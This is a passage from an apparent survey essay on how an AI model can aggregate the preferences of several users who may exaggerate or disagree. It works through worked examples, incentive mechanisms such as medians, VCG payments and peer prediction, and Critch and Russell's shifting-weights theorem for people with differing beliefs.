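The first row shows the sincere model, which assigns probability 1 to a false conclusion. If everyone exaggerates, the last row is correct, and the assistant learns nothing about B and keeps its prior.

Modelling people as strategic therefore corrects the assistant's overconfidence, but it doesn't recover the information that exaggeration hides. If Ben exaggerates too, the assistant in the last row estimates 0.8 for A or C and 0.4 for B, so it still makes the wrong choice. It would pick B only if its prior gave each person's usual values a probability above five sixths, and then their claims wouldn't affect its decision. People also still have an incentive to exaggerate under this model. If Ben is honest and Ana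 exaggerates, the assistant still picks A over B, by 0.8 to 0.6.

Conitzer and Walsh describe the revelation principle: roughly, whatever a procedure achieves with strategic people, another could achieve by asking for their true preferences and choosing their strategies for them. If everyone has a dominant strategy in the original procedure, the second one is strategyproof, so Gibbard's limits apply to it. An assistant could settle for a weaker guarantee, that honesty is best on average given what people expect of one another, but this guarantee would depend on the assistant knowing those expectations.

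False reports can also mislead the assistant later. Suppose A is closed the following week and the assistant still believes that Ana cares only about A. It will treat B and C as equal for her and choose C because Ben prefers it. Ana then gets 0, whereas the assistant would have chosen B if she had reported her values honestly. Conitzer and Walsh add that strategic voting favours people who know how the system works over those who don't.

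### How often people do it

People adapt their behaviour to systems that learn from them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) varied whether participants believed that their choices would affect later recommendations, and what they believed about how the system learned their preferences. It found that both beliefs changed what people did. In a survey at the end, nearly half the participants described definitely behaving strategically on the platforms they use themselves. These people were trying to improve their own recommendations and weren't competing with other users, so the figure doesn't measure how many would mislead an assistant at someone else's expense.

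Some users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay did act against others' interests. In 2016 Tay learned from conversations on Twitter, and within 24 hours a small group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this partly to how extreme the users' messages were and partly to how many they sent. Pranksters may not be typical of colleagues who have to eat together, however.

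There is less evidence about paid labellers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers, but it relies on the theory of Borda counts, not observed behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what a strategic labeller could achieve but don't measure how many try. A labeller who will never use the finished model has little to gain from steering it. Ana and Ben are more likely to be tempted to exaggerate, because they have to live with the assistant's choice and can see how it responds to what they say.

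## Ways of making honest instructions worthwhile

Ana loses nothing by typing that she cares only about A. If the assistant learned from dinners she actually ate, a misleading choice would leave her without a good meal. In their second paper, Fickinger and colleagues propose using this deterrent. They call a procedure collegial if people earn a large enough share of their reward through their own work, and the robot learns what they want by watching them do it.

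### Demonstrations that people have to live with

A person in the earlier model cared only about what the robot did after the demonstrations. The collegial version adds the reward from the demonstration itself. Person i now chooses the demonstration τᵢ that maximises

w × rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))]

where g is again the procedure that turns everyone's demonstrations into the robot's behaviour. The work weight w is how much the person cares about the direct results of their own demonstration, relative to what the robot does afterwards.

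Multiplying Ana's values by ten makes A, B and C worth 6, 4 and 0 to her. She demonstrates her preferences by eating one dinner at a restaurant of her choice, and the assistant then books one dinner for her and Ben. If she misleads the assistant by eating at B, she gives up 2 points, which count as 2w. If she eats at C, she gives up 6 points, which count as 6w. The most she can gain is 6, if her lie changes the booking from C to A. Once w is above 3, she loses more by lying than she can gain, whatever Ben does and whatever procedure the assistant uses.

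Two propositions in the paper generalise this:

- Proposition 2 assumes that rewards are whole numbers from 0 up to some limit L. If w > L, every procedure is straightforward, because a worse demonstration costs at least w and can gain at most L.
- Proposition 3 allows any rewards. Let Δ be the smallest gap between a person's best reward and any lower one. If w > L/Δ, every procedure is straightforward.

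Proposition 2 requires Ana's work weight to be above 6, while Proposition 3 requires it to be above 6/2 = 3. Gibbard's theorem does not rule out these results, because it applies to procedures in which people care only about the final outcome.

### Longer tasks need a larger weight

The argument is sound for one-step tasks but has a gap for longer ones, because L limits the reward for a single step while the objective adds up rewards over the whole task. In a task with T steps, the robot's behaviour can be worth up to T × L to someone, but a false demonstration may differ from the honest one in only one step. With whole-number rewards, w therefore has to exceed T × L.

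Suppose Ana and Ben each demonstrate ten dinners and the assistant then books ten. If Ana replaces one of her dinners at A with one at B, she loses 2w points and might gain 60, so the swap is certain to leave her worse off only if w is above 30. The original bound fails for a contrived procedure in which the assistant books A every time if the demonstrations contain an odd number of visits to B, and C every time otherwise. At w = 7, which satisfies Proposition 2, Ana would give up 14 points to gain 60 whenever Ben's demonstration has no visit to B. If Ben's has one, she should avoid B. Her best demonstration depends on his, so the procedure isn't straightforward.

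Proposition 3 has another problem with long tasks. Two routes can have almost the same total even if their individual steps differ a lot. A route worth 1 and then 0 beats one worth 0.5 and then 0.49 by only 0.01, although the best step is worth at least 0.5 more than any other. Both propositions also require each person to have a single best demonstration. If Cara likes A and B equally, she loses nothing by showing either one, and the better one to show may depend on what the others do.

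The work weight also falls as the assistant does more. If one demonstrated dinner determines a hundred later ones, and Ana cares equally about every dinner, she risks 2 points for a possible gain of 600. People therefore have the least reason to be honest with an assistant that does a lot from very little instruction.

The first paper by Fickinger and colleagues instead lengthens the demonstration. The robot lets each person choose many times, counts their most frequent choice as their vote, and then acts once. To change her vote, Ana would have to choose something other than A at least half the time. Over seven rounds, she would have to give up A at least four times and lose at least 8 points, while the robot's one dinner is worth at most 6 points to her. Seven rounds are therefore enough to keep her honest, but everyone has to make seven individual choices before the robot acts for the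 group.

### How much a small weight helps

Direct consequences reduce lying even when w is too small to eliminate it. Fickinger and colleagues consider a vote among three people over three options. The option with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. The values each person assigns to the options add up to 1. If votes have no direct consequences, a third of all possible sets of values give a voter some reason to vote for something other than their favourite. At w = 1, the share falls to a ninth.

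According to the first paper, a ninth of the values invite lying when people announce a choice but not when they demonstrate it. Based on the later paper's figures, the share should be two ninths.

A short calculation supports the later paper. Abandoning a favourite can help only when the other two voters are split between the remaining options. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, and a vote for the second choice makes it win. If the voter's best option is worth a and the second-best b, switching pays when

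(1 + w) × b > w × a + 1/3

People are tempted to switch to their second choice for a share of 1/(6w + 3) of all possible values, which is a third at w = 0 and a ninth at w = 1. Ana's second choice is worth 0.4, so without direct consequences she would gain 0.07 by switching to it. She stops being tempted once w passes one third, far below the general bound of 3. But the share never reaches zero, since some people barely prefer their favourite to their second choice.

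The researchers also simulated a grid with one honest demonstrator and one strategic one. The strategic demonstrator became honest at a work weight of about 100, and the group's welfare rose significantly. This threshold does little to test the two propositions, because the simulated demonstrator balanced direct reward against a squared difference in feature counts, which has different units from reward.

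A chat instruction has a work weight close to zero, though reputation can raise it a little. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the chatbot Tay would have avoided its problems if it had learned from people's work accounts, where abusive posts have consequences. Colleagues in a workplace channel also write under their own names, but they can't easily tell whether Ana really cares only about A. An assistant might learn more from where she eats when she is alone, because those choices affect her own meals.

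### Granting each choice only once

Favourites alone don't reveal the best total, so the second paper also proposes a procedure that draws out each person's full ranking. With M options, it works as follows:

1. In each of M rounds, the robot works with each person in turn and lets them choose an option. If they haven't chosen it before, they receive it, and it scores 1/t points, where t is the number of the round. A repeated choice earns nothing.
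2. After each round there is a small chance that the robot stops and picks an option at random. Over all the rounds, this happens half the time.
3. Otherwise, the robot picks an option at the end with probability proportional to its points.

People prefer good things sooner, so Ana asks for A first and B second. If she and Ben both list all three restaurants honestly, A and C score 1.33 points each and B scores 1. The robot then chooses B 30 per cent of the time, which gives an average total of 0.66 on the original scale. A purely random choice would average 0.67, so the procedure doesn't help Ana and Ben.

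It is meant to limit the damage in the worst case. The paper proves that the best possible total is at most of order √(M log M) times the average total the procedure achieves. The reasoning is fairly simple if each person's values add up to 1. An option that someone ranks in place t can't be worth more than 1/t to them, because the options above it are worth at least as much. Its points are therefore at least as large as its total value, so an option with a very high total has a good chance of winning on points. If no option has a high total, a random choice can't lose much. Combining the two cases gives a factor of at most

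√(M × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M))

| Number of options | Guaranteed share of the best total | Share guaranteed by a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 33% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 4% | 1% |

These shares don't depend on the number of people. They are weak guarantees, but they hold for any values that add up to 1, even though the robot learns only rankings.

The written procedure has a loophole. In the third round, Ana would rather repeat A than ask for C, because C is worth nothing to her and would gain a third of a point. The designer can close the loophole by requiring a new option in every round. An honest ranking is then best for Ana, even if she never receives the restaurants she lists. The draw on points is equivalent to picking a person at random and taking their first choice most often, their second choice half as often, and so on, so she always gains by moving a better option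 up her list. The draw is therefore one of the unilateral lotteries that Gibbard's theorem allows.

An assistant could therefore run this lottery on written rankings, without any shared work. But an instruction like "do A" doesn't rank all the options, and people who ask an assistant to book dinner may not accept a random answer.

### Taking the median

For language-model training, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that works with ordinary comparisons and no payments. It assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as detail or humour. The method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three stages (an MLE is a maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a labeller's answers most probable):

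1. It estimates each labeller's weights from their own comparisons, and surrounds the estimate with a confidence set of other weights that fit the answers nearly as well.
2. It takes the median across labellers separately for each feature, and does this for every combination of weights in the confidence sets.
3. It chooses the policy whose worst result under any of those medians is best.

Suppose Ben and Cara assign weights of 0.3 and 0.5 to humour, while Ana mildly dislikes it. The assistant tells jokes if the combined weight is positive.

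| | Ana honestly reports −0.2 | Ana claims −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight | 0.2 | −0.07 |
| Median weight | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With the mean, Ana can stop the jokes by exaggerating. With the median, any claim she makes leaves the result between 0.3 and 0.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that all strategyproof procedures work like the median in this sense, with the other people's reports fixing a menu of results and each person getting their favourite from it. Their own method of voting on each question blocks exaggeration by recording only which side a person takes. With two people, the usual median equals the mean, so it wouldn't protect Ben from Ana.

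If the method knew everyone's reported weights exactly, it would be strategyproof. Estimation errors make it only approximately so, because they can change the sign of a median. With d features and n comparisons per labeller, a labeller can gain at most an amount of order √(d/n) by lying, so making four times as many comparisons halves this bound. The bound also depends on how well the labeller's questions cover all the available policies, not just the best one, because a lie could lead to any of them.

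With k labellers, the loss of average welfare is at most of order

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

apart from logarithmic terms and the coverage of the best policy. The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean and shrinks as labellers join. The second grows with the number of labellers unless each one answers more questions. If the group doubles, each person has to make four times as many comparisons to keep it constant.

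The proof of the first term assumes that the median approaches the mean in a large group, which isn't generally true when opinions are lopsided. If two thirds of labellers give humour a weight of 0.1 and the rest give it −1, the mean is −0.27 but the median is 0.1, however many labellers there are. A median resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, even when they are sincere, so it would also let the college-advice chatbot leave out the Pell Grant.

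The method also makes the strong assumption that the average feature values of the available policies form a box, so that the designer can set each feature independently. For example, it would have to be possible for one answer to be both as detailed and as brief as the limits for each feature allow. Each feature then becomes a separate decision, and a lie about one feature can't influence the decision about another.

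The restaurant example doesn't satisfy this assumption, because choosing A means not choosing B or C. Suppose Cara values B at 0.6 and C at 0.4, and the assistant picks the restaurant with the highest median value. If everyone is honest, the medians are 0 for A and 0.4 for both B and C, so Ana has an even chance of getting B, and her expected value is 0.2. If she claims to care only about B, its median rises to 0.6, B wins, and she gets 0.4. This lie happens to produce the best total for the group, but it shows that using the median no longer guarantees that honesty is the best strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method also needs many comparisons from each person, but someone in a chat may give only one sentence.

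### Paying for honest answers

Payments can make honesty worthwhile without these restrictions on policies. The earlier example, in which Ana pays for what Ben loses, uses a scheme called VCG, after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to groups, such as departments of a company, that train one language model together. Each group pays the difference between what the others would get from a model trained without that group and what they get from the actual model. Both figures include a penalty for how far training moves the model from its starting point.

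Under fairly general conditions, any other payments that make honesty a dominant strategy can differ from these only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. Calculating the payments takes a lot of computation, because each group requires another training run. The company could reuse versions of the model saved during training, but it would lose the strict guarantee of honesty. Shorter extra runs would keep the guarantee, although some payments might then become negative.

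The researchers tested the scheme with Llama 2, an open-weight language model, and two groups, one wanting harmless answers and the other humorous ones. Without payments, a group could gain by overstating its size or by misreporting its preferences to counter the other group's. With payments, honesty gave the best result in every case tested, though the tests covered only these two kinds of lie. The scheme works because a sum of values can be split into one part per group. The scheme doesn't extend to Nash welfare or to the version of the minimum rule that Sun and colleagues consider.

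People may find comparing options easier than stating values. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, estimate people's costs from their choices between pairs of options and use the estimates to calculate payments. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons each person makes. In a simulated electricity market with 1,000 comparisons, a household could gain at most $0.03 by overstating its costs, compared with $0.22 when the operator simply paid people their estimated costs.

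This scheme requires the planner to know everyone's β, which Ana's and Ben's instructions don't reveal. A wrong β leads to wrong payments. The planner may also pay out more than it collects, and a chat assistant usually can't charge for instructions.

Other payments reward the answers themselves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer prediction, which pays people for subjective reports that nobody can immediately check. A typical scheme scores a report by how it correlates with other people's reports. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) note that people may care about more than their average score, for instance if only high scores earn a bonus. They want a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives a person at least as good a chance as lying of scoring above any given level. No existing scheme provided this without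 strong assumptions, so they designed one that does when each person has a yes-or-no signal to report. These schemes need one person's honest answer to be informative about another's. Two people who ate at the same restaurant can be scored against each other on whether it was noisy, but Ana's love of A may not be evidence of Ben's tastes.

An assistant could also pay in influence. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study workers who report on matters such as traffic and want their reports to count for as much as possible. After each round, the platform multiplies a worker's weight by

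1 − α × (average squared error)

where α controls how quickly inaccurate workers lose influence. Someone who believes there is a 60 per cent chance of congestion does best to report 0.6, with an expected squared error of 0.24. Claiming 0.8 would raise it to 0.28. Over many rounds, the platform's average error approaches that of the most accurate worker or falls below it. A median can fail to do this even when everyone is honest, because it never learns whom to trust.

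The platform can check these reports later against sensors in the road. An assistant has no such record of how much Ana would have enjoyed B. It could take her there and ask, but she might give a false answer to get A next time. Unlike Hao and Duan's workers, she may also be willing to give up some future influence for a better dinner tonight.

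## People who disagree about facts as well as goals

An honest instruction can mislead an assistant about a person's goal if the person and the assistant hold different beliefs about the facts. Suppose Mara and Joel manage a delivery company and both want a parcel to arrive as soon as possible. Mara says "take the motorway" and Joel says "take the coast road", because each believes their own route is faster. An assistant that assumes they share its beliefs will probably conclude that they have different goals.

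### One goal, two instructions

Suppose the assistant believes the motorway is faster, and everyone knows the coast road is cheaper because it has no toll. Before hearing from Joel, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to him wanting speed and 0.2 to him wanting to save money. The route he thinks serves his goal is worth 0.6 points more to him than the other. With β = 5, he names that route 95 per cent of the time.

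If Joel shared the assistant's beliefs and wanted speed, he would ask for the coast road only 5 per cent of the time. His request therefore lowers the assistant's estimate of the probability that he wants speed from 0.8 to 0.17. If he repeats it, the estimate falls to 0.01, so each request makes the assistant more confident in its mistake.

Now suppose the assistant allows a 30 per cent chance that Joel thinks the coast road is faster.

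| Joel's goal | Route he thinks is faster | Prior | Probability of "take the coast road" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Motorway | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Speed | Coast road | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Saving money | Motorway | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Saving money | Coast road | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.13 |

The probability that he wants speed is now 0.57. If the managers' goals conflicted, the assistant would need a rule for weighing speed against cost, but if only their beliefs differ, it can check the traffic.

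### Inferring beliefs and goals together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applies the same method to sequences of actions. Its model describes a person by their values, their beliefs, how noisily they choose, and how they deal with temptation. It infers all four together from what the person did.

In one example, someone walks to a vegetarian café by a long route that avoids a doughnut shop. They may have been avoiding temptation. But the route also passes a noodle shop, so they may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The model's conclusions about the person's beliefs and values therefore depend on each other. The person probably likes noodles if they were sure the shop was open, but if they knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence of whether they do.

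The researchers asked 40 people to explain this walk and 31 to explain another. For both walks, the three kinds of explanation people gave most often were also the three the model rated highest. In another test, someone went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that this person really preferred the café, because the doughnuts could have been lapses, and 54 per cent of 50 participants agreed. That result is too close to an even split to support the model strongly. The participants were also guessing, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than human guesses.

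Joint inference can't separate explanations that predict the same behaviour. In Joel's table, the last three rows all give his request a probability of 0.95. However often he repeats it, the probability that he wants speed settles at 0.24/0.44, or about 0.55, and that figure comes entirely from the prior.

The problem is more general, because a choice depends on beliefs and values only through their product. The value Joel expects from an option is

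Σ P(s) × r(option, s)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, such as clear or blocked roads. If the assistant doubles its estimate of P(s) for one state and halves the value of every outcome in that state, the expected value of each option stays the same. It can make a matching adjustment to the other states so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Joel may think the coast road is likely to be clear, or he may care more about what happens on days when it is clear. His choices can't show which unless the assistant assumes something more, for example that an early delivery is worth the same to him on any day.

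A person's uncertainty can also help an assistant infer their preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, and proves that an observer can more easily learn how people trade off two kinds of mistake when the decisions are more uncertain. Suppose Joel must decide whether to send a van over a mountain pass that may be closed. Almost anyone would send it if the chance of closure were 1 per cent, but if the chance were 30 per cent, his decision would help to show how much he minds a wasted trip compared with a late parcel. The assistant can infer this only if it knows that Joel believed the chance was 30 per cent.

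### The shifting-weights theorem

People sometimes differ in both goals and beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, ask what a robot should do for two such people. The two people choose the robot's policy before it observes anything, and each judges the policy by their own beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other.

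Critch and Russell prove that at every step a Pareto-optimal policy must choose the action that maximises

c₁ × P₁(observations | actions) × E₁[r₁ | history, action] + c₂ × P₂(observations | actions) × E₂[r₂ | history, action]

Each person contributes three factors:

- c₁ and c₂ are starting weights, which add up to 1 and stay the same throughout. The theorem doesn't determine them, so the two people have to bargain over them.
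- P₁(observations | actions) is the probability that the first person's original beliefs gave to everything the robot has observed so far, given what it did. This factor shifts weight towards the person whose beliefs predicted the observations better.
- E₁[r₁ | history, action] is the reward the first person should expect from the action. It uses that person's own beliefs, updated on what the robot has seen and done, and assumes that the robot will follow the same rule later. The calculation therefore starts at the last step and works backwards.

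The proof begins with the pairs of expected rewards that the robot can achieve. These pairs form a convex shape because the robot can choose between policies at random, so every Pareto-optimal pair maximises some weighted sum, c₁ × E₁[r₁] + c₂ × E₂[r₂]. Each person's expected reward is an average over the series of observations the robot might make, weighted by the probability that person gives to each series. The robot can therefore maximise the sum separately for each series, with each person's weight multiplied by the probability they gave to it.

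If both people have the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and drop out. The weights then stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

### Betting on a cake

Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake that none of them has seen. Each person values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green.

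Suppose their starting weights are equal. If the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The robot then compares these scores:

| Colour | All to Alice | Half each | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | **13.5** | 10 | 1.5 |
| Green | 1.5 | 10 | **13.5** |

It gives the cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green, so the two have in effect bet on the colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure of red and Bob is 90 per cent sure of green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet, compared with 20 from sharing. They prefer the bet only because they disagree so strongly. If each were 60 per cent sure, they would expect 18 from betting and would rather share.

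No fixed weighting produces this policy. Let a be Alice's weight and 1 − a Bob's. Whatever the colour, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30a, sharing it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − a).

| Alice's fixed weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Shares it | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |

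When Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, sharing the cake scores the same as giving it all to Bob, so the robot could use the colour to break the tie. For example, it could share a red cake and give Bob a green one. Alice would then expect 18 and Bob 29. But the robot never gives Alice more than half at this weight, so she can't expect more than 20. Likewise, Bob can't expect more than 20 when Alice's weight is 2/3. Every fixed weighting therefore leaves at least one of them expecting less than the 27 they would each expect from the bet.

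### Learning what people want and changing how much they count

The rule for shifting weights has the same form as Bayes' rule. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) make this explicit in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* by introducing a hidden variable that is either 1 or 2. If it is 1, the world works as the first person believes and the robot should pursue that person's goals. If it is 2, the world works as the second person believes and the robot should pursue the second person's goals. The starting weights act as the prior over this variable, and the shifted weights are the posterior.

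But the variable doesn't stand for any fact. The robot already knows that Alice and Bob each want cake, and it learns nothing about either of them from seeing a red cake. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, calls the variable a fiction that ties what is true to what ought to be done.

| | Updating beliefs about Ana's goal | Shifting weight between Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|
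| Rule | P(r \| m) ∝ P(r) × P(m \| r) | New weight ∝ starting weight × P(observations) |
| Starting point | How likely each objective is | How much each person counts at first |
| Evidence | What Ana says or does | What the robot observes about the world |
| Source of the probabilities | The assistant's model of how Ana chooses | Each person's own beliefs about the world |
| Result | A better estimate of what Ana wants | A different balance between known goals |

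The shared-objective model confuses the two, which is why Ben lost influence when Ana repeated "do A".

If Alice and Bob had the same goal, as Mara and Joel do, the weights could be probabilities. The robot would work out whose beliefs about the world were more accurate and use those beliefs to serve both people.

### Whether agreeing to bet is enough

Alice and Bob both want the bet, but for incompatible reasons. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that such agreement has no moral force. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some want the bridge to end the old way of life and expect that it will. The others want to keep the old way of life and expect the bridge only to make it a little more convenient. Mongin argues that an outside observer needs reasons to favour the bridge, and that people's preferences are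 not reasons by themselves. The observer can rely only on the citizens' own reasons, which conflict.

Beliefs also differ from tastes in that they can be wrong. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) study a model of markets in which people hold conflicting beliefs. They prove that if at least two people who disagree receive something, a division of goods that is optimal by those beliefs can't also be optimal by the true probabilities, whatever those are. For example, if there is really a 90 per cent chance that the cake is red, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob on average. A lottery that ignored the colour, giving Alice the whole cake 70 per cent of the time and sharing it otherwise, would also be worth 27 to her but 6 to him.

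Economists have proposed tests for separating bets like this from useful agreements. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, ask whether everyone could still prefer the agreement if they all held some single belief. The cake bet fails, because Alice prefers it to sharing only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. By contrast, an inventor who is 90 per cent sure of success can sell half her future profit to an investor who puts the chance at 30 per cent. Both would still want that deal if they held either of those beliefs. (In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson later argued that the test may be too narrow for people who can't put a probability on an event.)

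Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, judge a bet by everyone's combined payoff instead. They describe two economists who bet $100 on whether a pillow contained natural down. Finding out meant cutting it open, and the winner had to pay $50 for a new one. Each was 90 per cent sure of winning and expected to gain $35, but together they were certain to lose $50. The cake bet also fails this test, because giving one person the whole cake is worth 30 in total and sharing it is worth 40, whatever the colour.

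These tests rule out some agreements but don't provide a general rule for what to do. Blume and colleagues know of no compelling way to judge welfare when beliefs differ, and they don't find the ordinary Pareto standard compelling either. Mongin also describes an impossibility theorem about an observer who has one set of probabilities and one utility function, and who follows every unanimous preference. Under some technical conditions, the observer must take either the probabilities or the utilities from a single person, and under a stronger version of the Pareto principle no such observer can exist. The robot in Critch and Russell's theorem avoids this by pairing each person's beliefs with that person's goals.

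Critch and Russell accept the bets because they want people, companies and states to share AI systems instead of racing to build rival ones, and a policy that looks better to everyone at the start makes sharing more attractive. The objection seems stronger when people already share an assistant. Alice and Bob may accept a bet they wrote into a contract, but colleagues who ask it to pick a restaurant haven't agreed to lose influence whenever they are wrong about opening hours.

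### What happens to the person who was wrong

The losses can also grow over time. Suppose the robot divides a new cake every day, and Alice and Bob hold their original beliefs about each one independently. Every red cake multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by nine. After three red cakes, the ratio is 729 to 1. If the fourth cake is green, the ratio falls to 81 to 1, so Alice still gets all of it, although Bob predicted its color correctly.

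The person whose beliefs are closer to the truth wins in the long run, even if those beliefs are wrong. If 60 per cent of the cakes are red, Alice's estimate of 90 per cent and Bob's of 10 per cent are both poor, but Alice's is closer, so she eventually gets almost every cake. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) found the same pattern in markets. In any Pareto-optimal division, whether someone's consumption eventually dwindles to nothing depends only on people's beliefs and how heavily they discount the future.

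Desai and colleagues demonstrated the shift with a simulated robot on a frozen lake. Two people wanted it to reach different goals. The first believed its moves always worked, while the second believed they failed 20 per cent of the time. On a lake where moves always worked, the robot set off towards the second person's goal. Each successful move was 1.25 times as likely under the first person's beliefs, so eight in a row multiplied that person's relative weight by about six. The robot then turned towards the first person's goal.

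The robot's first move on a slippery lake failed. The first person had considered this failure impossible, so their weight fell to zero, and no later observation could raise it.

The researchers also estimated how much reward the losing person still expected at each step. On the reliable lake, the second person's expectations stayed high until the robot turned, then dropped sharply. Desai and colleagues warn that someone in this position may want to stop cooperating.

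The theorem allows for people who dislike risk. If half a cake were worth 28 to Alice and Bob instead of 20, the robot would share the first cake, because each would expect only 27 from betting. But this protection weakens as evidence accumulates. After two red cakes, Alice has about 99 per cent of the weight, and the robot gives her the whole second cake.

Designers could instead guarantee everyone a minimum share, but the resulting policy might no longer be Pareto-optimal when judged by the beliefs people held at the start. In NIPS's published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), one reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality and thought they often prefer a fairer result.

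### Sharing evidence before acting

The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that each knows what the other believes, each knows that the other knows, and so on. It also assumes that neither wants to revise their beliefs after learning what the other thinks. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. They add that it would be enough if the robot had no way of mediating the disagreement.

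Many disagreements wouldn't last that long. Brunnermeier and colleagues list three sources of conflicting beliefs: different information, different priors and mistakes in updating. If people differ only in their information, talking should help. Mongin cites a proof by Robert Aumann that two people with the same prior must agree once their current probabilities are common knowledge.

Mongin also shows how much an assistant can miss if it collects opinions without the evidence behind them. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 1 per cent of the balls are white, look at it privately and put it back. Both draw white, so each thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. An assistant that averaged their opinions would also arrive at 1 per cent. But someone who hadn't drawn a white ball would have said 99 per cent, so the two answers together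 show that both balls were white and the number is certainly even. The two people would realise this too if they heard each other's answers.

The assistant could show Mara and Joel the current travel times. If Joel accepts that the motorway is faster and now asks for it, the probability that he wants speed rises from 0.57 to 0.96. If he accepts the figures and still asks for the coast road, the probability falls to 0.06, and the assistant has found a real difference in goals.

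Alice and Bob might refuse such help. If the robot showed them the cake before they chose its policy, they would have nothing left to bet on, and with equal weights it would share the cake, giving each of them 20. But before seeing the cake, each expects 27 from betting, so both would rather choose the policy first. An assistant that values the total of 40 from sharing would have to show them the cake against their wishes.

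People may also trade information. Critch suggests that Alice might accept a lower starting weight in return for something Bob knows, but leaves the procedure for future work. The robot would also have to learn people's beliefs, which they may not be able to state precisely.

They may not report it honestly either. In the cake example, Alice can gain by lying, although another of the NIPS reviewers hoped that the theorem would discourage cheating because people gain from supplying a model that predicts well. Suppose Bob is honest and Alice claims to think red and green equally likely. With equal starting weights, the robot still gives her the whole of a red cake, because that scores 7.5 and sharing scores 6. If the cake is green, the robot now shares it, because sharing scores 14 and giving it all to Bob scores 13.5. Alice's expected value under her real beliefs rises from 27 to 0.9 × 30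 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, while Bob's under his own beliefs falls from 27 to 18.

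## When to ask, whom to ask and when to defer

Asking Joel could show whether he wants speed or savings, but it would interrupt him, and his answer might not change the route. An assistant therefore needs a way to judge whether a question could help enough to justify the interruption.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists use the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after an answer instead of before it. For a question q with possible answers y,

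VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × (best expected value after y) − (best expected value now)

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for language-model assistants. The assistant subtracts the burden on the user of answering each possible question from that question's value. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise it acts.

Suppose Ana and Ben are each either moderate or intense. A moderate person values the restaurants, from favourite to least favourite, at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and an intense person values them at 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The assistant starts with even odds on each person's type and assumes β = 5. Ana says "do A" with probability 0.71 if she is moderate and 0.97 if she is intense, so after hearing her the assistant puts the probability that she is moderate at 0.42. It reaches the same figure for Ben when he says "do C".

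If the assistant acts now, its best choice is A or C, with an expected total of 0.42 × 0.6 + 0.58 × 0.9 = 0.77. B scores 0.45. If Ana and Ben first said truthfully how they feel, the assistant would choose as follows:

| What the answers reveal | Probability | Best choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are moderate | 0.177 | B | 0.8 |
| One is intense | 0.487 | The intense person's favourite | 0.9 |
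| Both are intense | 0.336 | A or C | 0.9 |

The average total is 0.88, so the answers add about 0.11, and asking is worthwhile if the combined burden on Ana and Ben is less than that. Only a third of the gain comes from discovering that B is best. The rest comes from the middle row, where the assistant learns whose favourite to choose instead of guessing.

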